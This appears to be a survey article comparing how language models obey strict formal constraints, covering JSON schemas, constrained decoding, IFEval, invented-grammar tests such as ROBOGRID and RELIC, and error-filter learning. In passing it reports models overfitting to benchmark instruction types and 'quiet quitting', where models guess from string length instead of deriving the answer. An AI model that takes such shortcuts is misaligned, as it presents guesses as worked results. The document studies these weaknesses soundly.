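# How frontier language models differ in obeying strict formal constraints

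## What strict formal constraints are and how obedience is measured

Much of the text that large language models write is for people, who can ignore a stray comma. A growing part of it goes straight into another program, such as a compiler, a database or a script that edits files, and these programs tolerate few errors. One missing brace in a data file will usually stop the program that opens it, even if the data is sensible.

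A strict formal constraint is a rule about an output's form that a program can check with a yes or no, such as "use exactly three bullet points" or "write a file that the Python parser accepts". The program that checks the output is the validator. It may be a parser, a compiler, a schema checker or a ten-line script that counts bullet points. By contrast, *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) uses "write with a funny tone" as an example of an instruction without a clear standard, since two careful readers can disagree about whether a reply was funny.

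Researchers usually score tone, persona or audience by using another language model as a judge, so the score depends on the judge. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *COMPLEXIF*, gave identical responses from 14 models to three judges. A model's score differed by 7.1 points on average between the most lenient judge and the strictest. A script that counts bullet points gives the same result every time. But scripts like this check only form, so a weather request that names Bergen when the user asked about Oslo can still pass.

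### Grammars, schemas and tool calls

A context-free grammar is a set of rewriting rules that defines exactly which strings belong to a language. Here is a three-line grammar for a command that moves something to a position:

```
command = "move(" number "," number ")"
number  = digit | digit number
digit   = "0" | "1" | "2" | "3" | "4" | "5" | "6" | "7" | "8" | "9"
```

The bar means "or". The grammar produces a string by starting from `command` and replacing names with their right-hand sides until only quoted characters remain. `command` becomes `move(`, a number, a comma, a number and a closing bracket. Each number can become a single digit, and the digits can become 3 and 4, so the grammar accepts `move(3,4)`. It rejects `move(3, 4)` because no rule produces a space. A human reader would take the two for the same command, which is why models trained on human text make this kind of mistake.

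The rule for `number` refers to itself, so a number can be any length. Rules like this also allow nesting. If an argument can be either a number or another whole command, then `move(move(1,2),4)` is in the language, and so is the same pattern nested fifty levels deep, provided every bracket closes.

For data, the usual notation is JSON, a plain-text format that stores keys and values inside braces. JSON Schema is a standard way to state which keys, types and values a JSON document may contain. This small schema describes a request for a weather report:

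```
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "city": {"type": "string"},
    "unit": {"enum": ["C", "F"]}
  },
  "required": ["city", "unit"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The document `{"city": "Oslo", "unit": "C"}` is valid, but `{"city": "Oslo", "unit": "celsius"}` is not, because `enum` lists the only values that `unit` may take. The last line of the schema also rules out any key beyond the two named ones, so adding `"country": "Norway"` would make an otherwise valid document invalid. The full standard has many more keywords. *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) describes some that limit the length of a list and others that set a pattern a string must match.

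Schemas matter so much for language models because of tools. A tool call is text in which a model names a function and its arguments for a program to run. The developer declares each tool's name, arguments and types in a tool schema, and the weather schema above could serve as the argument part of one. Ronacher (2026), in *Better Models*, goes through the mechanism. The server folds the conversation, the developer's instructions and the list of tools into one long prompt with special markers. At some point the model generates text that fits the learned pattern for a call, with the arguments inside:

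```
{"city": "Oslo", "unit": "C"}
```

At this stage the call is only text, and nothing has run. The harness is the software around a model that supplies its prompt and tools and runs its tool calls. It parses the text, validates the arguments against the schema, runs the function and puts the result into the model's next prompt. If validation fails, the model receives an error message and usually tries again.

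### Two ways to get valid output

A developer can describe the format in the prompt, perhaps with an example or two, let the model write freely, and run the validator on the finished text. Better prompts raise the share of valid outputs, but *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (Reddy, Walker and colleagues, 2026) points out that they don't guarantee valid output.

How often prompting alone fails depends heavily on the format. Geng and colleagues assembled almost 10,000 real JSON schemas and had Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a very small open model, write documents for them after two worked examples. With only the prompt to guide it, the model produced valid documents for 90% of the schemas in a set of simple function calls, but for only 13% of GitHub schemas with 100 to 500 fields. A frontier model would do far better, but the size of the drop is a reason to doubt any claim that a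 model follows JSON schemas at a fixed rate.

The alternative is constrained decoding, which blocks any token that would break the grammar or schema at each step of generation. Normally the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary and the software picks one. Under constrained decoding, a second piece of software, often called a grammar engine, tracks the output's position in the grammar. Before each pick, it applies a mask that sets the probability of every token the grammar doesn't allow next to zero. It then scales up the remaining probabilities so that they again add to 1. The software picks a token, the engine updates its position, and the process repeats until the output ends.

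A model filling in the weather schema has written `{"city": "Oslo", "unit": "` and must now supply the value. For simplicity, this example assumes that each candidate is a single token.

| Next token | Model's probability | Allowed by the schema | After masking and renormalising |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.55 | yes | 0.92 |
| celsius | 0.40 | no | 0 |
| F | 0.05 | yes | 0.08 |

The allowed tokens hold 0.55 + 0.05 = 0.60 of the probability. Dividing each by 0.60 gives 0.92 for C and 0.08 for F. In general, if *p*(*z*) is the model's probability for token *z* and α is the total probability of all allowed tokens, the new probability is *p*(*z*)/α for an allowed token and 0 for any other. Reddy and colleagues call α the feasible mass. The mask prevents the word "celsius" from appearing in the output of this model, which would otherwise break the schema four times in ten.

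The mask can distort the model's choices. In the same example, suppose the model had put 0.95 on "celsius", 0.03 on C and 0.02 on F. The feasible mass, α, is then only 0.05, and renormalising gives C 0.60 and F 0.40. The document is valid either way, but it now specifies Fahrenheit 40% of the time, although the model originally put 98% of the probability on the two spellings of Celsius. Reddy and colleagues measure this distortion as the natural logarithm of 1/α, which is about 0.5 in the first version of the example and 3.0 in this one. They show that the distortions add up over the steps of an output.

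The paper's example asks a model to solve 3(2*x* − 1) = 81 and put the answer in a single JSON field. Constrained decoding produced well-formed JSON with the answer 27, which is the value of 2*x* − 1, instead of the correct answer, 14. Letting a one-billion-parameter model write a free draft first, and using constrained decoding only for a second, final version, raised its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 15.2% to 39.0%.

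By contrast, Geng and colleagues found that with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, every engine they tried matched or beat free generation on three reasoning tasks, and the best one raised GSM8K accuracy from 80.1% to 83.8%. This is probably compatible with the earlier finding, because their model was larger and their schema put a reasoning field before the answer field, which let the model work through the problem before answering. The damage seems to come more from forcing an answer into a format too early than from the mask itself.

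The guarantee has other limits. *GrammarRL* (2026) notes that a token is allowed if at least one valid completion can follow it, even if the model gives every such completion a tiny probability. Sampling valid outputs in proportion to the model's own probabilities would require adding up the probabilities of all of them, which is generally impractical. *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) adds that the guarantee covers what the decoder can emit, but not what the output means or whether generation finishes. For example, a document that reaches a length limit halfway through an object is still broken.

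Engines can also enforce a schema incorrectly. Geng and colleagues call an engine over-constrained if it blocks documents that the schema permits, and under-constrained if it allows documents that the schema forbids. Several developers offer a strict mode that uses constrained decoding to enforce a tool's schema while the model generates a tool call, though only for schemas within certain limits.

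### Pass rates

Most outputs have to meet several constraints at once. Write *v* = 1 if the validator for a constraint accepts the output and *v* = 0 if it does not. Xu and colleagues then define a pass on a task with *k* constraints as the product

pass = *v*₁ × *v*₂ × … × *v*ₖ

which is 1 only if every single factor is 1. The task-level pass rate is the share of tasks on which this product is 1. The constraint-level pass rate is the share of single constraints met, over all tasks together.

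One case shows how harsh it is to multiply the scores. A user asked for a poem that followed a rule about quoted phrases and began each sentence with the last word of the one before. Claude Opus 4.6 obeyed the quotation rule and got two of the three links between sentences right. But one sentence ended in "sea" and the next began with "Sea-light". The checker rejected that link and scored the linking rule 0, so the product was 1 × 0 = 0 and the whole task counted as failed.

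A model can therefore have a high constraint-level pass rate and a much lower task-level pass rate. If a model misses six of the hundred constraints in a set of ten tasks with ten constraints each, its constraint-level pass rate is 94%. Its task-level pass rate is 40% if the six misses fall in six different tasks, but 90% if they all fall in the same task.

In one half of the test by Xu and colleagues, the 24 longest tasks had 15 to 20 requirements each, with an average of 16.5. Claude Opus 4.6 met 94.6% of these requirements and passed 51.4% of the tasks. (Language-model judges decided most of these items, but the arithmetic is the same for formal checks.) If misses were independent, the expected pass rate would be about 0.946 to the power 16.5, or 40%. The actual rate is higher because misses are concentrated in some tasks. The same pattern appeared in the half of the test that programs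 score, where every model passed more tasks than independent failures would predict, by an average of 3 percentage points with two constraints and 6 with three.

When a program consumes the output, the task-level rate is the rate that matters, because a validator rejects a document with 49 good fields and one bad one. The constraint-level rate is better for diagnosis. A score means very little unless readers know which of the two rates it is.

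### Error profiles

Neither rate shows what went wrong. A model's error profile is how its failures divide among kinds of error. Suppose two models each make 100 calls to the weather tool and fail 10 times, the first always failing because it writes "celsius" for the unit and the second because it adds a `country` key that the schema forbids. Their scores are equal, but a harness that deletes unknown keys would repair all of the second model's failures and none of the first's. A developer choosing between them needs the error profiles as much as the scores.

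Models mostly agree on which broad types of constraint are hard. Xu and colleagues sorted their program-checked constraints into seven families and ranked the families by difficulty for each model. The median rank correlation between two models was 0.86, and constraints on sentences were among the three hardest families for all 14 models. Pass rates within a family can still differ widely. On layout constraints, GPT-OSS 120B and Qwen3 32B passed about 32%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 73.2%.

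*Harness-IF* (2026), a test of how coding agents follow their instructions, reports results for each rule separately. Across 242 rules that all 12 models attempted, the correlation between a model's pass rates and the group average ranged from 0.57 to 0.89. The model at 0.89 had trouble with largely the same rules as the others. For the model at 0.57, the group average explains only about a third of the variation in pass rates from rule to rule. Some of the remaining variation is probably noise, but much of it could come from failures specific to that model.

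### IFEval and its ceiling

This way of scoring models owes much to IFEval, a benchmark that Zhou and colleagues at Google published in November 2023. *LIFT* (2026), a later benchmark, describes it as the first of its kind. Human raters were slow and expensive, and model judges could be biased, so Zhou and colleagues used only instructions that a short program could verify. They chose 25 types, including a minimum number of words, a fixed number of bullet points, all lowercase, no commas, and an entire reply in JSON. They added one to three of these to ordinary writing requests, used a language model to remove contradictory combinations and vary the wording, and edited the results by hand, which left 541 prompts.

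Even simple checks can wrongly fail a response. A model told to end an email with "P.S. I do like the cake" might print the sentence in bold, and the asterisks that mark bold text would make an exact comparison fail. Zhou and colleagues therefore reported both a strict score and a loose one, which also accepts a response if it passes after such markers, its first line or its last line are removed. The loose score can wrongly pass a response, since cutting a line can bring an overlong reply under its word limit. The November 2023 version of GPT-4 met every constraint on 76.9% of prompts by the strict score and 79.3% by the loose one. It met 83.6% of individual constraints by the strict score.

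Later models have raised those scores so far that little room for improvement remains. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports 95.9% for GPT-5 and a range of 93.3% to 95.9% for the top five proprietary models. With 541 prompts, sampling error alone can produce a gap of roughly that size between two equally good models. Dong and colleagues also found that some of the original prompts were flawed or ambiguous, and a few bad prompts matter more when only 4% of answers fail.

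Two studies also give reason to doubt that the high scores reflect a general skill. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) argue in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* that most models have overfitted to the 25 types. Their evidence is that leading models of that time scored below 50% on IFBench, their set of 58 new types. Dong and colleagues kept the original types but wrote nine close variants of each prompt, changing the wording, the task or a number, or adding a harmless extra request. They counted a success only if a model passed the original and all nine variants. GPT-5 fell from 95.9% to 78.4%, the smallest relative drop of the 46 models they tested. Gemma-3-IT-27B rose from 17th to 7th among the open models.

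## Writing programs in a grammar invented for the test

To rule out the kind of practice that may have raised IFEval scores, researchers can invent a language, put its grammar in the prompt and ask for a program. No model can have seen the language in training, so it has to work from the rules it is given.

Li, Chen and Yu (2026), in *Diagnosing CFG Interpretation in LLMs*, built such a test and called it ROBOGRID. A simulated robot moves around a grid, turns and picks up objects. Programs can repeat commands or make them depend on what the robot is holding. The grammar contains rules like these:

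```
stmt: action_stmt | loop | if_stmt
loop: LOOP INT TIMES LBR stmt+ RBR
action_stmt: DO action END
```

A statement is an action, a loop or a conditional. A loop consists of a keyword, a whole number, a second keyword, and one or more statements in brackets, so loops can be nested. The names in capitals stand for fixed strings that the prompt also lists. With ordinary English keywords, a program that turns the robot left three times could be `loop 3 times [ exec turn left end ]`.

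The main experiment uses what Li and colleagues call an alien lexicon, in which random strings replace the keywords and even the plus and multiplication signs. The same program might then read `v_takv 3 v_gqge [ v_qnuc v_hosk v_rimb v_ojrp ]`. The rules are the same, but a model can no longer guess what a command does from its name.

### Three tasks and three measures

In the simplest task, the model gets a grammar and a program and judges whether the program is valid. In goal-conditioned generation, it gets a starting state and a target state and writes any program that takes the robot from one to the other. In instruction-to-code generation, it translates step-by-step English instructions, such as "Move backward ((4 times 4) times (4 plus 3)) steps", and is told to keep their nesting. Each task had 200 samples with a maximum nesting depth of 10. The models reasoned step by step but were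 given no worked examples.

Li and colleagues score the written programs with three measures, each stricter than the one before:

- The program parses under the grammar.
- It also leaves the robot in the same final state as the reference program.
- Its structure, as a tree of nested statements and expressions, is also identical to the reference program's.

Suppose the instruction is to turn left (4 × 4) + 3 times. A program with a missing bracket fails all three measures. A program that gives the number of turns as 18 parses but leaves the robot facing the wrong way. One that gives it as 19 passes the first two measures but fails the third, because it replaces the sum with a single number. The second measure can pass a wrong program by luck, since 15 left turns leave the robot facing the same way as 19.

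The results, in percent, were:

| Model | Judging: correct | Goal: parses | Goal: right end state | Instructions: parses | Instructions: right end state | Instructions: same structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 86.0 | 100 | 96.5 | 68.5 | 60.0 | 39.5 |
| GPT-5-mini | 83.5 | 100 | 90.0 | 65.0 | 60.5 | 6.0 |
| GLM4.7 | 65.0 | 74.5 | 68.5 | 44.5 | 38.5 | 24.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 92.0 | 96.0 | 76.5 | 40.0 | 34.5 | 19.0 |
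| GPT-5.2 | 75.0 | 95.5 | 60.0 | 38.0 | 16.0 | 10.0 |
| Mimo-V2-flash | 79.5 | 69.5 | 54.0 | 21.5 | 17.5 | 9.0 |
| GPT-5-nano | 70.0 | 76.5 | 71.5 | 9.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| MiniMax M2.1 | 41.0 | 91.5 | 85.5 | 8.5 | 6.0 | 2.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 51.0 | 62.5 | 58.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Li and colleagues tested no Claude or Gemini model, so ROBOGRID can't place Anthropic's or Google's models in this order.

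With 200 samples, a score *p* has a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/200). At *p* = 0.5 this is 3.5 percentage points, so the 95% margin is about ±7 points. The margin shrinks as scores approach 0 or 100%. The margin for the difference between two models' scores combines both errors and can reach about ±10 points.

On parsing instructions, DeepSeek-V3.2's 3.5-point lead over GPT-5-mini is therefore well within the noise, as are the gaps among GLM4.7, Qwen3-235B and GPT-5.2. The 20-point drop from GPT-5-mini to GLM4.7 is larger than the noise. On structure, DeepSeek-V3.2 is clearly first, 15 points ahead of GLM4.7, and Qwen3-235B's lead over GPT-5.2 also exceeds its margin of error of about 7 points. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, at 10.0% and 6.0%, are too close to separate.

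### The order changes with the task

Qwen3-235B scored highest at judging whether programs were valid, but its own code parsed on only 40% of the instruction tasks. MiniMax M2.1 scored lowest at judging, with 41%. A model that always answered "valid" would score roughly 50%, so some of MiniMax M2.1's answers may have been missing or in the wrong form. It came third at reaching a goal state, ahead of Qwen3-235B and GPT-5.2, but wrote valid code for only 8.5% of the instructions.

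The goal task is easier partly because the model can choose which program to write. In one example, a robot starts at (0, 0), facing north, and must finish at (0, 46), facing west. The program can move it forward 46 squares and turn it left, without loops or conditions. The instruction task requires the model to use the nested parts of the grammar. MiniMax M2.1 could evidently write short valid programs, but it had trouble when the program had to be long and nested.

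GPT-5.2 unexpectedly scored 30 points below the smaller GPT-5-mini on goal states and 27 points below it on parsing instructions. Li and colleagues don't report how much hidden reasoning each model could use, and a lower setting for GPT-5.2 could explain much of the gap. It would be rash to conclude that the larger model is worse at following grammars in general.

### Where the programs fail

Li and colleagues conclude that models often preserve surface syntax but lose the meaning. In their results for the instruction task, however, the parser, which is the first check, rejected more programs than the other two checks combined for nine of the ten models. Of 200 programs by DeepSeek-V3.2, 63 did not parse, 17 parsed but ended in the wrong state, and 41 reached the right state with a different structure. The remaining 79 passed all three checks.

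GPT-5-mini's errors were distributed very differently. 70 of its programs failed at the parser, only 9 at the end state and 109 at the structure check. Most of the structure failures may be simplifications. One of the failures that Li and colleagues print has 19 where the reference has `(4 * 4) + 3`, and another merges nested conditions into a flat chain. They don't count these errors by model, so this explanation is a guess. If it is right, their term for GPT-5-mini's result, "semantic collapse", is too strong, since 93% of its valid programs put the robot in the right state. The simplification would still matter to a developer who later wanted to change one of the fours to a five.

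The parser rejected 124 of GPT-5.2's programs, and another 44 parsed but ended in the wrong state, so only 42% of its valid programs reached the right one. Constrained decoding could remove nearly all the parser failures in this test, but it would not correct the valid programs that do the wrong thing, just as a JSON document can fit its schema and hold the wrong values. Real specialised languages show the same gap between valid syntax and correct behaviour. *DSL-Bench* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) found that 31% of outputs across 18 such languages passed a syntax check and only 12% did what the task required.

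In one of the printed syntax errors, the model writes the grammar's own names, `DO MOVE forward 5 END`, instead of the strings they stand for. In another, it copies the English wording and writes `3 times 2` where the language needs `3 * 2`. A third wraps a whole conditional in the keywords that belong around a single action, and a fourth lacks a closing bracket after several levels of nesting. Some programs are valid but wrong because they use the wrong logical connective, or because they stop after a complicated subtask and leave out the remaining steps.

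### Depth, branches and familiar words

Li and colleagues varied one feature at a time in instruction-to-code generation to find out what makes the task hard. They tested only one model, Mimo-V2-flash, so the effects may differ in size for other models.

Nesting depth mattered most. At a maximum depth of 2, 42.0% of programs parsed and 39.0% had the right structure, so nearly every program that parsed also had the right structure. At depth 10 the figures were 21.5% and 9.0%, and at depth 20 they were 10.0% and 0.5%. Reasoning before answering also had a large effect, since without it only 9.5% of programs parsed even at depth 2. Worked examples didn't help. With five of them, the parse rate at depth 10 was 21.0%.

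The parse rate also fell, from 21.5% to 13.0%, when every conditional had an "else" part. Deeper arithmetic and logical expressions cut structural matches from 9.0% to 4.0%, a drop that barely exceeds sampling error. Switching the language's syntax to the nested parentheses of the programming language Lisp lowered the parse rate to 16.0%, but with 200 samples that could be noise.

The evidence on familiar keywords is the weakest. Replacing the random strings with English words raised the share of programs that parsed from 21.5% to 24.5%, and the share that reached the correct end state from 17.5% to 21.5%. Li and colleagues say this confirms that models guess what commands do from their names. But the 3-point gain in parsing is 6 programs out of 200, and the margin of error for that comparison is about 8 points, so the experiment neither confirms nor rules out the effect.

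A larger study gives better evidence, though it asked models to predict what programs do, not to write them. Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, gave 11 models a small C-like language with formal rules for what each symbol does. In one variant, unfamiliar symbols replaced the usual ones. In another, familiar symbols exchanged meanings, so that "+" meant subtraction. The accuracy of three models on programs adapted by hand from real code, with the rules in one of the study's two notations, was:

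| Model | Usual symbols | Unfamiliar symbols | Exchanged meanings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 94% | 97% |
| GPT-5-mini | 99% | 94% | 79% |
| o3-mini | 100% | 84% | 41% |

Unfamiliar symbols hurt performance, but for most models, familiar symbols with new meanings hurt it much more. On long machine-generated programs, even Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 69% to 49% with unfamiliar symbols, and to 26% when familiar symbols exchanged meanings. Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics*, found the same weakness in open models that only had to judge whether a program would run. In a notation designed for models to write, ordinary keywords with unusual meanings are probably a bigger problem than strange keywords.

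### Recognising strings under larger grammars

ROBOGRID has a small grammar and deep programs. *RELIC* (Petty, Hu and colleagues, July 2026) tests the effect of grammar size. It uses 200 randomly generated context-free grammars, with up to 500 rules that turn one name into two others and further rules that turn names into symbols such as `t43`. The model sees a grammar and a string of 1 to 50 symbols, and says whether the grammar generates the string. The invalid strings are random sequences of symbols, which should be easier to reject than valid strings with one small change.

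The researchers averaged accuracy on valid and invalid strings, so a model that always gives the same answer scores 50%. They ran the OpenAI models in April and May 2025. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did best with 70.4%, followed by GPT-4.1-mini with 63.4% and o4-mini with 59.2%. GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-4.1 scored about 54%. Three small open models, two from Google's Gemma 3 family and one distilled from DeepSeek-R1, scored at chance.

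GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-nano scored almost the same but made opposite errors. GPT-4.1-nano accepted a larger share of strings as they got longer, including nearly all strings of 50 symbols, while GPT-4.1 rejected most strings at every length. If used to filter programs before compilation, GPT-4.1-nano would let nearly all long invalid programs through, and GPT-4.1 would block many valid ones.

Every model got worse as grammars grew, and with nearly 500 name-to-name rules, all scored at or below chance. Accuracy also dropped quickly once strings passed 5 to 15 symbols. Some loss is expected because standard parsing algorithms need time proportional to *G* × ℓ³, where *G* is the number of rules and ℓ is the length of the string. Going from 10 symbols to 50 with the same grammar multiplies the work by 5³, or 125.

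The number of tokens the models generated peaked on fairly short strings, at around a tenth of the limit, and then fell as the strings got longer. Petty and colleagues used GPT-5 to classify the written reasoning of the GPT-4.1 models. They found that these models tried to derive short strings from the rules, but from about the same point increasingly guessed from clues such as the string's length. The researchers call this "quiet quitting". For o3 and o4-mini, whose reasoning is hidden, they infer it from the token counts alone.

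Recognition tests are a poor substitute for writing tests, however. In ROBOGRID, the model that judged programs best wrote invalid code for 60% of the instructions, while the model that judged them worst wrote valid programs for 91.5% of the goals. RELIC's random grammars also differ from designed languages, in which a bracket or keyword usually shows which rule applies. A parser for RELIC's grammars has to search through many possible derivations.

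### Later models and unfamiliar languages

Petty, Goe and Linzen (2026), two of whom had worked on RELIC, tested whether models can produce sentences that follow a grammar. In *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction*, they wrote grammars that each define two invented languages, and asked models to translate sentences between them. GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini were nearly perfect on the smallest grammars and shortest sentences, but accuracy fell sharply as grammars grew towards several thousand rules.

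Word order made almost no difference to GPT-5's performance, so it could apply the rules for rearranging a sentence. Spelling and vocabulary caused more trouble. GPT-5 did best when the target language used Latin script, worse with Cyrillic and Hebrew, and very badly with Hebrew that marks its vowels. Across models, the most common errors were choosing the wrong word from the target language, inventing words and leaving source words untranslated. A parser would reject an invented word but could miss a wrong noun, because the sentence can still be grammatical.

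*Evaluating the Formal Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models through Chomsky Hierarchy* (Dong, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 115 tasks about formal languages. Many require the model to trace an abstract machine step by step. Overall, o3 got 27.8% fully right, Qwen3-235B 23.5%, Claude Sonnet 4 20.9%, GPT-5 20.0% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 18.3%. The order changes with the type of language. Qwen3-235B led on regular languages, which need only a fixed amount of memory, and o3 led on context-sensitive ones, where a model may have to keep several counts equal. But each type has fewer than 30 tasks, and even o3's overall lead over GPT-5 is within sampling error.

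For newer models, the closest evidence comes from real languages that almost nobody uses. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) gave five models the documentation for languages such as Brainfuck, which has eight one-character commands, and Whitespace, in which only spaces, tabs and line breaks count. The best models solved all 80 problems in Python. On a single attempt, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each solved 2.5% in Brainfuck and none in Whitespace. Up to five rounds of feedback from the interpreter, the program that runs the code, raised GPT-5.4's Brainfuck score to only 6.2%.

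These scores count only working programs, so they don't show how often the syntax was valid. The error analysis separates syntax errors from other failures. In the rarest languages, including Whitespace, models mostly failed to write valid code. In Brainfuck, which has far more public examples, the main obstacle was translating an algorithm into code that behaved correctly.

Results changed dramatically when the models worked as coding agents, with files, a command line and unlimited test runs. In Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026), *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, the average scores over four of these languages were:

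| Model | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 86.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 32.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 24.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.3% |

GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 often wrote Python programs to generate code in the unfamiliar language instead of writing it directly. On one Brainfuck problem, Claude Opus 4.6 first submitted 1,884 bytes of handwritten code, which failed. It then wrote a Python generator that produced 24,500 bytes of Brainfuck, which passed every test. When Sharma and colleagues forbade generators, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 27 of the 80 Brainfuck problems, down from 64, and GPT-5.4 solved 29, down from 79.

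Written advice to use a generator didn't help the weaker models much, but working helper code often did. With the helper code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 64 Brainfuck problems instead of 12 and GPT-5.4 mini solved 53 instead of 5, while Claude Haiku 4.5 only improved from 4 to 7. The models tested in ROBOGRID had to write every bracket themselves. An agent that could generate the robot language from Python would probably make far fewer syntax errors.

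## Mistakes in existing formal languages

Unlike ROBOGRID's invented language, existing formal languages appear at least a little in models' training data, and each has its own compiler or parser. Researchers can use them to study whether mistakes depend on the language or the model. If all models make the same mistakes in a language, one repair script will work for all of them, but a developer who switches models will have to write a new one if the mistakes differ by model.

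### How PALLA learns a model's mistakes

Kim, Berg-KirkPatrick and D'Antoni (2026), in *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models*, built an algorithm called PALLA that turns a model's recurring mistakes into small programs called prefix filters. A filter reads what the model has written so far and reports whether it contains a known mistake. PALLA learns filters for one model and one language at a time:

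1. It collects outputs from the model, such as 50 programs.
2. The compiler checks them, and PALLA groups the failures by the first error message.
3. For each group, a second model (GPT-5.4-mini) compares failed outputs with valid ones and writes candidate filters in Python.
4. PALLA keeps a filter if it catches failures in its group and fires on at most 1% of valid outputs. Otherwise the second model learns what went wrong and tries again, up to a fixed limit.

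PALLA runs three rounds of this process because blocking one mistake often exposes another. As soon as a filter fires, the software abandons the output and starts a new one.

Many filters are very simple. One of the languages was MLIR, which compilers use internally to represent programs, here neural networks. Qwen2.5-7B kept calling an operator named `torch.aten.softmax`, which does not exist. A filter that searches for this name and two similar ones fired 130 times while the model produced 200 test programs. In TypeScript, Qwen2.5-14B kept assigning new values to constants, as in this example:

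```
const total = 0;
total = total + 5;
```

The compiler rejects the second line because `const` forbids any later change.

A few recurring mistakes account for many of the failures. PALLA learned 20 MLIR filters for Qwen2.5-7B, and the three most active caught 51.7% of the model's invalid programs. Constrained decoding with an MLIR grammar could not prevent these mistakes, because the grammar accepts a made-up operator name if it has the form of a name. With filters, the share of Qwen2.5-14B's MLIR programs that compiled rose from 27.5% to 71.0%.

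### One model's filters on another model's errors

Kim and colleagues then ran each model's filters on the other models' failures. The five models, all small and open, were three sizes of Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. The last column of this table shows whether the models all worked on the same tasks.

| Output | Own errors caught | Other models' errors caught | Same tasks? |
|---|---|---|---|
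| MLIR programs | 69.4% | 24.4% | no |
| Molecule strings | 56.7% | 13.9% | no |
| SQL database queries | 36.3% | 22.8% | yes |
| Dialogue summaries | 83.4% | 68.1% | yes |
| TypeScript programs | 68.6% | 65.3% | yes |

Kim and colleagues conclude that error patterns differ greatly between models in some domains and overlap in others. That seems right, but the last column suggests another reason for the low MLIR and molecule figures. In those two domains, the prompt let models write any valid program or molecule. Only a model that writes softmax functions can make mistakes in them, for example, so some of the difference may come from which programs or molecules the models wrote.

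Two of the domains also provide little evidence about formal languages. An "error" in a summary was a leaked name, phone number or other private detail, and names were the most common leak for every model. Some molecule filters targeted strings that broke the rules of chemistry, while others targeted valid molecules that would make poor drugs. The most active filters mostly targeted the latter.

A low transfer rate can also mean that a filter is narrow. One filter for Qwen2.5-14B rejected any molecule with three carbonyl groups (a carbon atom double-bonded to an oxygen), and it also caught many of Llama's bad molecules. Llama's filters described similar molecules in more detail and did not catch Qwen's bad molecules.

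The TypeScript figure is off in the other direction. One filter for Qwen2.5-1.5B rejects any output that starts with a space or a new line, because that model almost always leaves the function empty after such a start. Gemma often starts valid programs with a new line, so the filter rejects good and bad programs alike. The remaining Qwen2.5-1.5B filters still caught 56.0% of Gemma's failures, though there were only 25.

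Many of the shared TypeScript errors were ordinary slips, such as missing punctuation, a missing return value or a value of the wrong type. Studies of other mainstream languages also found common patterns. *Multi-LCB* (2026), which compares models on programming problems in many languages, calls the error distributions "remarkably stable across models". In *Unreliable in Practice?* (2026), missing imports and incompatible types were the two main compile errors in every language tested.

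### Frontier models in MiniZinc and Dafny

MiniZinc is a language for scheduling problems and puzzles. The programmer states the conditions that a solution must meet, and a solver searches for one. In *CP-SynC*, Song and Cohen (2026) had five models write MiniZinc programs for 100 problems. Each program had to pass four checks in order: it compiled, the solver found a solution, the solution was in the required format, and the solution passed tests that the same model had written.

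Syntax errors were the most common kind overall. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite made the most syntax errors, but few errors at the solver or in the final tests. It was the smallest model in the study, so this result is weak evidence about Google's larger models. Claude Sonnet 4 made the fewest errors in total.

The retry budget makes these counts hard to interpret. A model could repair a failed program up to four times, and each repaired version went back to the first check. Suppose one model writes five versions and none compiles. It adds five syntax errors to the count and no other errors. A second model's first version has a syntax error, the solver finds no solution for the next three, and the fifth is correct. It adds one syntax error and three solver errors. The first model looks better at logic only because none of its programs reached the solver. Song and Cohen give this as the likely reason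 for Gemini's low counts at the later checks.

The results of the last check also depend on how well a model writes tests. Claude Sonnet 4's tests wrongly rejected 14.7% of the reference solutions, against 22.7% to 26.0% for the other four models, so Claude's programs probably faced fewer false alarms. But Claude also had the highest final accuracy, solving 86.3% of problems, against 67.0% for Gemini and 77.7% to 82.3% for the rest. Its lead is real, but the error counts can't show how much of it comes from better syntax.

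Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier that tries to prove a program correct. The verifier needs annotations that state, for example, what must be true before a function runs and what stays true each time a loop repeats. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs*, Faria, Trigo and colleagues (2026) removed the annotations from 110 programs and asked models to write them. Of the outputs from GPT-4, a 2023 model, 27% contained syntax errors, compared with 1% of those from Claude Opus 4.5.

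"Syntax" here includes undefined names and mismatched types as well as parse errors. The percentages cover all attempts, including repairs, and a model stopped once it had solved a program. With up to ten attempts per program, GPT-4 solved only 34.5%, so its total includes many repeated failures on programs it never solved. A script moved some misplaced annotations to the right position before the verifier ran.

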